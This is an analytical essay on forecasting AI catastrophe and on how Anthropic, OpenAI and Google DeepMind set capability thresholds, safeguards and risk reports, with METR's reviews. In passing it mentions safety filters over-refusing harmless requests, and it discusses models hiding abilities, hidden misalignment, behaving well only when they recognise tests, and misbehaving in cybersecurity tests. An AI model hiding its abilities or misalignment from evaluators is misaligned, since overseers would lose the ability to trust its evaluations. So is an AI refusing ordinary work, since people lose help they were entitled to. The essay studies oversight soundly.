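Narayanan and Kapoor think this difference encourages uncertain forecasters to report the high end of their range. In a note, they say more precisely that the scoring rules reward reporting the mean, while a forecaster's "true belief" may be closer to the median. As the lognormal example showed, the mean can be several times the median, so calibration requires part of what they describe as inflation.

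### Forecasts that differ by orders of magnitude

Forecasts of AI catastrophe vary enormously because there is so little to check them against. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard that compares the median forecasts of four leading AI models with those of a panel of human experts. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the institute's 2022 tournament. Lohn's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a study that compared people sceptical of AI risk with people concerned about it.

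| Forecasters | Event caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI models, September 2026 | At least 10% of people die | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | A similar catastrophe | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | – | – | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction | – | – | 3% |
| Sceptical group | Existential catastrophe | – | – | 0.1% |
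| Concerned group | Existential catastrophe | – | – | 25% |

Some of the variation arises because the questions differ, and extinction is a much narrower event than the death of a tenth of humanity. But people also disagree when the question is the same. The sceptical and concerned groups' estimates differ by a factor of 250. Even the four AI models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute also cites a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and describes it as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

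The institute takes the AI forecasts seriously mainly because a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That is good evidence of skill on questions that people can score, but it doesn't show whether 0.47% is a better estimate than 0.05%, for the reason Narayanan and Kapoor give.

These disagreements don't affect every decision. If a precaution is worth taking when the risk by 2050 is above 1%, the expert panel's figure and all four AI models' forecasts support taking it. If it is worth taking only when the risk is above 4%, the AI models' median of 6% supports taking it, but the expert panel's 2% does not.

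### What to do with a number nobody can check

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability with similar past events, a reliable theory, or judgement. Insurers have past car accidents, and astronomers have physics and thousands of small asteroid impacts. Forecasters of human extinction by AI have no comparable events or theory, so they rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government owes people a better reason than a forecaster's judgement before it restricts their freedom. They favour policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible.

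This is a strong objection to basing a costly restriction on the average answer to a survey. It is a weaker objection to using probabilities at all, because a government that refuses to state one still has to decide what to do. If it declines to require a $1 million safeguard against a $200 million loss, it is acting as if the risk were below 0.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves rely on judgement when they predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They accept that forecasts may help companies make their own decisions.

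Lohn would keep the probability but also ask experts how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. For example, if you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one side has a star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides have stars in the same proportion as the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility measures how much you don't know.

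Two experts who both say "25%" may therefore mean very different things. One might have strong evidence that the chance is one in four, which makes belief and plausibility both 25%. The other might have almost no evidence either way, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. A decision-maker should be much more willing to pay for research in the second case, but can't tell the two cases apart from the 25% figure alone.

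The two extra numbers don't determine whether to install safeguards, however. With a threshold of 0.5%, a belief of 0.1% is too low to justify them, while a plausibility of 99.7% is far above the threshold. Someone who always acted on plausibility would take nearly every precaution against any poorly understood danger, much like someone who assumes that a system always fails if the expert is wrong. Lohn also acknowledges that the methods for combining experts' answers can give different results. In one of the paper's examples, one expert assigns a 15% probability to a catastrophe and another assigns 20%, and both assign the rest to no catastrophe. One standard rule gives a combined plausibility of about 4%, and another gives 32%.

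Other researchers make forecasts they can score sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend forecasting milestones such as test results and economic effects, and the Forecasting Research Institute has its AI models forecast smaller incidents as well as global catastrophes. A developer could likewise forecast the inputs to its uplift model, such as how many weeks outsiders will need to get past a new safeguard or how many accounts it will ban for suspicious requests, and compare its forecasts with the results every few months.

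Such checks can show that assessors routinely exaggerate or understate the inputs they can measure, which lets them correct the bias. But the checks can't test the last step, in which a successful attempt leads to mass harm. If the measurable inputs are within 20% of the truth but the estimate of deaths per attack is ten times too high, the final figure will still be roughly ten times too high.

For harms that come in many sizes, assessors can sometimes estimate the frequency of large events from the frequency of small ones, as astronomers do with asteroids. Suppose 100 cyberattacks a year each cause more than $10 million of damage, and attacks become ten times rarer with every tenfold increase in damage. About one attack a year should then exceed $1 billion, and about one every ten years should exceed $10 billion. A few years of data could test this pattern for the smaller attacks. The estimate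 for the largest attacks would still be too low if AI mainly helped attackers carry out those, which have the fewest past examples.

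## Why do developers add safeguards before a danger has been shown?

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put extra safeguards on a model that nobody had shown to be dangerous, because they could not rule the danger out. A developer can add safeguards on this basis without inflating its risk estimate, by lowering the level of risk at which it acts. This approach makes sense when the burden of a safeguard is small compared with the harm it might prevent. It is harder to defend for a step as drastic as halting development, and the prospect of having to take such a step can distort the risk assessment.

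### Two rules for one estimate

Suppose the assessors of the biology model think there is a 10% chance that it has reached the capability threshold. Two developers could both record that estimate and still act differently. One that acts only when a danger has been shown might wait until the chance passes 90%, so it would release the model without the extra safeguards. One that acts when it can't rule the danger out might add the safeguards whenever the chance is above 5%.

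Among 100 such models, about ten will have reached the threshold. The first rule leaves those ten unprotected, while the second puts unnecessary safeguards on the other 90. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed danger again does 19, the first rule results in about 190 units of harm and the second in about 90.

Nobody can rule out a danger completely, so the rule needs a cut-off, such as the 5% in this example. Anthropic's policy in 2025 described the cut-off in words instead of a number. When Anthropic first applied the policy's stronger protections, it explained that they were required unless the company had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold.

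### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against theft of the model and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The evidence on biological weapons that Anthropic published at the time was mixed.

| Test | Claude Opus 4's result | Anthropic's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: average score with the model divided by score without it | 2.53 | Acceptable at 2.8 or below; significant extra risk at 5 or above |
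| First long virology task | 83% | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% points to it |
| Second long virology task | 72% | Same |
| Knowledge questions answered better than experts | 17 of 33 | Concern at 27 of 33 |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. The ratio of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic thought it too close to the limit to rule out the danger. The uncertainty from such small groups supports that judgment. If the published spread of 13 points is a standard deviation between participants, groups of nine give a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 3.6, so the true ratio could easily have been above 2.8, though probably not as high as 5.

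The trial could hardly have shown the danger by this measure either, because the comparison group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic did have an alternative limit for raw scores. It also considered written plans a much weaker guide than real attempts, but kept a similar limit "to be conservative". The later laboratory trial, in which AI helped novices far less than it had in written tests, suggests that this choice added caution.

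Anthropic installed filters, separate AI models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. At first the filters covered only biological weapons. The company also paid people to report ways to get around them, and used more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic acted early to have the protections ready before a model needed them and to start improving them. The rule also let Anthropic release the model while it was still studying the danger.

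Anthropic still had room for judgement. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, both between the two limits, and Anthropic left it under the older protections after considering all the evidence.

More than nine months later, the question about Opus 4 was still open. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-resourced randomised trial. Anthropic had said it might remove the protections if Opus 4 proved not to need them. It has since applied them to stronger models, including Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic treats as able to help people make known chemical or biological weapons.

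### OpenAI, from biology to hacking

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use software. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology, which it defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2025). These included training the model to refuse suspicious requests and sending some conversations to experts for review. OpenAI took the same approach with its next main model, GPT-5.

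*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biosecurity, praised the decision as an example for other developers. But the ASL-3 label can confuse readers. A reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it treated as if it had. Publishing the label with an estimated probability that the model has reached ASL-3 would answer that question.

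OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests that it uses as "canary thresholds", or early signs of danger. A model must do well on all three to count as possibly High, but doing well doesn't prove that it is. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three:

- On professional hacking puzzles, it matched its predecessor.
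- When asked to find and exploit flaws in web applications, it succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor.
- In simulated attacks on whole networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor. It needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass a scenario.

There was also evidence against a High rating. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model failed a scenario that required it to evade detection software. Irregular, an outside security company, tested it on a separate set of multi-stage attacks, and it solved none.

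Tests like these are better at ruling out a danger than at establishing it. Suppose 20 of 100 models are High and all 20 pass, along with 20 of the other 80. A model that fails is then not High, but a model that passes has only a 50% chance of being High. That chance would be more than enough for OpenAI to justify safeguards under a "can't rule it out" rule.

OpenAI also counts a refusal as a correct answer when it decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Most of this adjustment can be a bias correction. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the questions and answers 80% of the rest correctly, for a raw score of 56%. If it would have done equally well on the questions it refused, its true score is 80%. Counting every refusal as correct gives 86%, so 24 of the 30 added points correct the underestimate and the other 6 are a safety margin.

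OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful requests, monitored its use, and sent some high-risk requests to a less capable model. It also required frequent users of GPT-5.3-Codex's riskier abilities to verify their identity. A month later, OpenAI extended its High cybersecurity safeguards to a general-purpose model (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). If OpenAI can't rule out a danger for one model, it will rarely be able to do so for a stronger one, so the extension isn't evidence that the first decision was right.

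### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its critical capability levels, the points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Its 2024 framework aimed to test models each time their effective computing power grew sixfold and after every three months of further training. The company wanted the alert to leave an "adequate safety buffer" between tests.

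Suppose a model reaches the critical level at 80% on some test, and models gain 10 points between tests on average but never more than 15. An alert at 65% would always come in time. Ten of the 15 points allow for expected progress, and the other five are a margin for faster progress. In practice, nobody knows the largest possible gain. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer based on a sixfold increase, but the company admitted in 2024 that its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence (Anthropic, 2026).

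In August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model gave detailed technical knowledge and could help with some stages of an attack. The company needed more study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level, so it added filters, monitoring and penalties for abusive accounts in the meantime.

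By November Google DeepMind had decided that Deep Think had not reached the critical level, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). This doesn't mean the safeguards were a mistake, since a developer that acts on a 10% chance of danger should expect most of its alarms to be false. The finding is also not fully independent of the earlier judgement, because the same company made both and changed its definition of the critical level in between. Under the old definition, a model reached that level if it could significantly help someone with few resources cause mass casualties, whereas the new one requires that its help would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did not reach even the alert threshold under the new framework, but Google DeepMind kept the safeguards.

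Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to set off the alert for cyberattacks, and Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro also reached it. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that Gemini 3.1 Pro did too. Google DeepMind judged that none of these models had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 older hard challenges but none of 13 newer ones from start to finish.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risk is still acceptable and the critical level is distant. Moving the threshold makes sense if it was first set too low, but a developer could also do it to avoid an inconvenient alert. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed other parts of the update but criticised the company's continued reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

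### The grey zone

Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the kind of policy Anthropic adopted. They hoped tests would show when models became dangerous, pushing companies to add protections and giving governments a reason to require them. A company could keep going if less careful rivals did, but it would have to say openly that continuing was no longer safe.

Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect one clear line between safe and dangerous. A developer may be unable to make a good case that the risk is low long before anyone can make a broadly convincing case that it is high. Karnofsky calls the period in between the "grey zone" and expects AI companies to stay in it for a long time. If one company stopped development there, others would probably carry on, and Karnofsky fears that people would see the pause as a false alarm.

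A developer might install filters in the grey zone but refuse to pause because the two actions have different thresholds. Suppose a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm. Filters have drawbacks equal to 10 units and would prevent 80% of the harm, so they are worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 10/800, or 1.25%. A pause has drawbacks equal to 200 units and would prevent only 25% of the harm, because rivals soon release similar models. It is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds 200/250, or 80%. An estimate of 10% therefore justifies the filters but not the pause.

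Anthropic's old policy required protections against state-backed attackers for models with more advanced capabilities. Karnofsky thought the company could not build these protections in time without pausing, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had reached those capabilities would therefore have been very damaging to the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked them, but doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. In February 2026 the company dropped its implied commitment to pause unilaterally.

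Incentives complicate the case for keeping caution out of the risk estimate. If a policy demands a very burdensome response, the people who would bear the burden have a reason to push the estimate down. A less burdensome response reduces that pressure. In early 2026, Anthropic found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

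Critics replied that Anthropic had broken a promise. Some said its employees had told them the policy was binding, and argued that a commitment means little if the company can rewrite it once it becomes inconvenient. Karnofsky answered that the policy had always allowed for revision and that no leading company would have paused alone. He may be right, but his answer also supports the critics' view that outsiders should never have relied on the promise.

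Other critics objected that Karnofsky treated political support for a slowdown as something outside Anthropic's control. They wanted its leaders to say publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. If that persuaded governments to restrain rivals, a pause in the example might prevent 80% of the harm instead of 25%, and the threshold would fall from 80% to 25%. Critics also pointed out that Anthropic's leaders stood to gain financially from continuing. A regulator without that interest might see less downside to a pause.

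Research only partly supports the fear that false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. Weather warnings don't reliably lose their effect when most are false, and people respond better when warnings include a probability. A company that paused could say it saw a 10% chance of danger, and would look less foolish if the danger turned out not to exist. But a rival AI company may profit from dismissing the warning, unlike people in the path of a tornado, who have strong reason to listen.

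### What precaution costs

Safety filters block some legitimate requests. In Anthropic's research, an early version of its filters refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would refuse 3,800 more, nearly all harmless. The company says it significantly reduced such errors before it installed the filters on Opus 4, and it exempts some vetted organisations.

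Google DeepMind found that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think sometimes refused harmless requests and scored 9.9% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on following instructions while remaining safe. The company didn't attribute this to the safeguards against weapons, so the figure doesn't measure their effect on the model's usefulness.

The early filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model, or about $24 million for every $100 million a developer spends running the model. Anthropic called the extra computing for the version it installed "moderate".

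Staff time is harder to measure. OpenAI describes its first High cybersecurity safeguards as the result of an intensive, "months-long" effort across the company. Karnofsky says Anthropic's filters required work from many teams that had other priorities. He believes the policy made the model much harder to misuse for weapons, but isn't sure this was worth the effort.

Anthropic's security work is a clearer example of precaution displacing other safety work. The company concentrated on preventing theft of its models, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky worries that this led it to neglect many smaller, less glamorous security improvements. If so, a developer that counts only money spent and requests blocked will underestimate the downsides of precaution and set its threshold for acting too low.

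### The European safety margin

The EU's code of practice also builds caution into the decision by requiring a safety margin. A developer that signs the code may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable with the margin included. The margin must be "appropriate" to the risk, and the developer should consider how accurate similar assessments have been.

The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying law on general-purpose AI, including through fines. The Commission would need to know the size of a developer's margin to decide whether it was appropriate.

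According to its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind applies a safety margin when it decides whether a model may have reached a critical capability level (CCL). If the evidence leaves the question open, it labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL". The report explains what the margin is for but doesn't give its size. Google DeepMind also sets its alerts early and keeps some safeguards on models that haven't reached them. Each choice may be sensible, but together they make it impossible for an outsider to tell how cautious the company is overall.

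### Limits on risk or limits on capability?

A developer could avoid some of this confusion by first deciding how much risk it will accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a limit a risk threshold. For example, a developer might decide that a model must not raise the annual chance of a certain kind of cyberattack by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler et al. recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on those, because capabilities are easier to measure.

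Suppose the developer of the biology model will accept an extra risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. Its risk model predicts that much risk at a test score of 55%, so it sets its capability threshold there. If a laboratory trial then shows that any given score carries only half the risk the developer had assumed, the developer should raise the threshold to the score that now corresponds to 1 in 1,000. A developer that had picked 55% just because it seemed a worrying score would not know how to respond to the trial.

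Koessler and colleagues expect risk thresholds to make it harder for companies to decide what risk is acceptable after seeing the result. But they warn that a strict limit gives companies a reason to underestimate risk, the same pressure that Karnofsky described. They also consider AI risk estimates too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions, and think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the limits.

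British nuclear regulation suggests a way to handle AI models that have not been shown to be either safe or dangerous. The regulator treats an annual risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Regulators could likewise require an AI developer to add every reasonably practicable safeguard without anyone having to prove that the model was dangerous.

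Since 2024, developers have moved partway toward basing safeguards on estimated risk. Google DeepMind's critical levels for weapons and cyberattacks now refer to expected harm, and Anthropic's policy now calls for reports that quantify risk. But capability thresholds are still the usual trigger for extra safeguards, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers. Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework still relies primarily on capability levels and doesn't define "severe scale" numerically.

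That framework also lets the company consider what rival models can do. If a rival has already released a similar model with few safeguards, another release may add little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single calibrated estimate of added risk, but if every developer uses it, each can judge its own contribution acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. A limit on total risk would therefore be necessary even if each model's added risk were limited.

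## Are developers' own risk reports calibrated?

A developer can add safeguards to a model without saying how large it thinks the danger is. Anthropic now publishes risk reports that are supposed to include such estimates, but they rate most dangers in words such as "low", so nobody outside the company can yet tell whether the ratings are calibrated. METR's reviewers have agreed with the ratings they examined but were less satisfied with the arguments behind some of them. In November 2026, Anthropic stopped the reviewers from publishing most of the evidence they had found most useful.

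### Stating the risk instead of proving safety

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy worked much like a safety case. The company had to argue either that a model was below a capability threshold or that its safeguards met the standard for models above it. If it could do neither, it had an implied commitment to stop. Under the new policy, assessors estimate how large the risk is. Assessors who found a 3% chance of catastrophe would fail to make a safety case, but they would satisfy the new policy by reporting that estimate in a risk report.

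Under the old policy, Karnofsky felt strong pressure to find that models fell short of thresholds. Such pressure can change a result without anyone lying, because assessors make dozens of small choices about tasks, time limits and scoring, and they can settle each doubtful one in favor of that finding.

Critics think Anthropic's new policy removed the protection along with the pressure. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes an exchange between Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies for an advocacy group, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin objected that the policy drops the commitment to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

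Suppose ten future models each warrant a pause. Under the old policy, the assessors resist the pressure three times and give way seven times, so there are three pauses and seven false findings. Under the new policy, they report all ten risks accurately, but the company never pauses. The new policy is better only if someone else, such as a board, a regulator or the public, acts on at least a few of the ten reports.

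Ryan Greenblatt also worries that the older approach, writing safety cases, biases researchers. Someone who spends months assembling reasons to think a system is safe may end up persuaded by them. Calling the document a risk report doesn't remove this danger, because assessors can still write it to argue that the system is safe.

### The chain of claims in the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which is 186 pages long, on 14 August 2026. It covers four threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings (a model acting against its developers' intentions where that could do great damage), automated AI research, known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and new kinds. The misalignment section is still structured like a safety case. It rests on eight claims, most of them that some part of the danger is small.

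| Claim | Subject | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong abilities that they hide | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| 3 | Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed and that affects a model's behaviour generally | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed and that appears only in some contexts | Low |
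| 5 | Safeguards prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Likely |
| 6 | Safeguards prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | Anthropic has considered the right threats | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody builds in deliberately | Low |

Four arguments support the "very unlikely" in claim 3. Anthropic judges hidden, general misalignment "unlikely" based on either its experience with earlier models or its assessment of the current ones. It judges such misalignment "somewhat unlikely" based on either its experience with deliberately adversarial training or its examination of how it trained the current models.

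How far four moderate arguments add up to a strong one depends on how much they overlap. Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, and that each figure is what one argument alone would justify, starting from even odds. If the arguments are independent, multiplying the odds gives

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.018

or a probability of about 2%. If they all rest on the same underlying evidence, the combined figure is no better than the strongest argument gives alone, which is 20%. A model that behaved well only because it recognised its tests could undermine several of the arguments at once, so the right answer probably lies between the two.

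### How likely is "very unlikely"?

In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that an invasion of Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, later asked colleagues what odds they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Organisations have since tried to standardise such words, but their definitions differ. US intelligence agencies define "very unlikely" as 5–20% and "unlikely" as 20–45%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines them as 0–10% and 0–33%.

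Suppose that a catastrophe requires a model with strong hidden abilities (unlikely), severe hidden misalignment (very unlikely), and safeguards that fail. Since Anthropic thinks the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work, give them a 40% chance of failing. Taking the middle of each official range, and treating the three as independent, two careful readers would get

| Scale | Hidden abilities | Hidden misalignment | Safeguards fail | Result |
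|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate panel | 16.5% | 5% | 40% | 0.33% |
| US intelligence | 32.5% | 12.5% | 40% | 1.6% |

A reader with an action threshold of 0.5% would take a precaution under one scale but not the other. The example leaves out other parts of Anthropic's argument, and its assumption of independence is too optimistic, because a model with strong hidden abilities would find it easier to hide its aims and defeat the safeguards. But the fivefold difference comes entirely from how the two scales define the same words. A developer can prevent it by printing a numerical range next to each grade.

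Some people object to putting numbers on AI risk. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Gold (2026) objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most people will treat a figure from someone in his position as an expert estimate, although nobody has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. This is a fair warning about personal guesses, but it is less persuasive against numbers in a company's risk report, because readers will act on some probability anyway and will have to make one up if the report doesn't give one.

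Hubinger's figure also doesn't contradict Anthropic's ratings, because they differ in scope. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Hubinger helped to review, judged the risk from the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Hubinger was talking about everything anyone might build in the next ten years.

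### Ratings that Anthropic revised

The August report contains a rare admission that an earlier rating was wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with Anthropic's models to help train them. About 50,000 people had access. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the logging, so no one noticed.

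Anthropic then used another model to check every message people had sent in those months, and the model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people were trying to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap very probably did no harm, but it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

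This corrected a bias, since February's assessors had not considered the contractor platforms at all. The company also rightly concluded that the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". An assessor who finds one overlooked gap should expect others and include them in the estimate.

Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", but it is harder to tell whether this change was conservative or calibrated. The company cited recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, but added that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". If it still believed the risk was "very low" but reported "low", it added a margin without saying how large. But the incidents may have made it trust its arguments less, in which case calibration required the increase. Suppose the arguments still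 imply a risk of 0.1%, but the risk would be 2% if they were wrong. When the chance that they are wrong rises from 5% to 20%, the best estimate rises from about 0.2% to 0.48%.

Readers can't tell which of these happened, and people inside the company disagreed too. Before publication, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment, access to internal documents and asked it to look for omissions. In a review that took 24 minutes, Claude wrote that the decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company" and that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident instead of publishing an outline. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report without addressing the first two in more detail. Anthropic's admission is stronger evidence than the review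 itself, which is weak because the model was reviewing its own maker.

Over many reports, a calibrated assessor's upward and downward revisions should balance out. So far, only Anthropic's change to its biological rating counts as such a revision, because it applied to the same models at the same date. The misalignment rating rose between reports that covered different models, so the rise could reflect stronger models being more dangerous.

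Changes to thresholds make the record harder to follow. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon used to apply to models that could "significantly help" people who might build them. It now applies to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may significantly help potential weapon builders but do not meet the new threshold. Someone who compared only the verdicts would see "not crossed" both times and might conclude that the danger had not grown.

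### What METR found

METR had already reviewed part of the first Risk Report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. In May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of staff who used the model, which asked coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely.

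METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had only had the report's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a field. So the rating was probably right, but the argument for it would have given little protection if the model had been more capable.

METR reviewed two sections of the August report in October and November, with very different access to information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) was part of a longer investigation that used extensive private data.

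| | October review: misalignment | November review: automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence METR saw | The internal report | The private report, benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews |
| Anthropic's rights | To veto the review or redact any part | To redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |
| Redactions | None | In the linked investigation, most of the evidence METR found most informative |
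| METR's conclusion | Questioned the method, agreed the risk was low | Agreed the risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic read their draft. The lack of redactions is less impressive because they had seen little that would need redacting. In November, METR could judge evidence that its readers mostly could not. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

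Outside evaluators' access to Anthropic's models has grown quickly. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 with a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, and said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten working days with the model and received scores on 212 benchmarks, but Anthropic could edit the published summary. In October Anthropic let a METR team into its offices, with access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

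### A low risk and a crossed threshold

In November, METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low and also thought Anthropic's models had plausibly set off an early warning. These judgments are consistent because the rating and the warning concern different questions.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the warning threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. Anthropic crosses it when its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup.

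In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

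The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which matters most near a threshold. Suppose Anthropic saw a 35% chance that the true factor was above two. "Not yet" would then be more likely to be right than wrong. But if a wrong "no" is again 19 times as bad as a wrong "yes", the company should treat the threshold as crossed whenever that chance is above 5%.

The chance of catastrophe could still be tiny. Say that it is 0.3% over the next six months if the threshold has been crossed and 0.1% if it has not. The best estimate is then

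0.35 × 0.3% + 0.65 × 0.1% = 0.17%

Learning for certain that the models had crossed the threshold would raise the estimated risk to only 0.3%, which many people would still call low. The warning is useful because it comes while the risk is low and the company still has time to prepare stronger protections.

By October, most of the METR team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, and other reasonable assumptions gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, read the result as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

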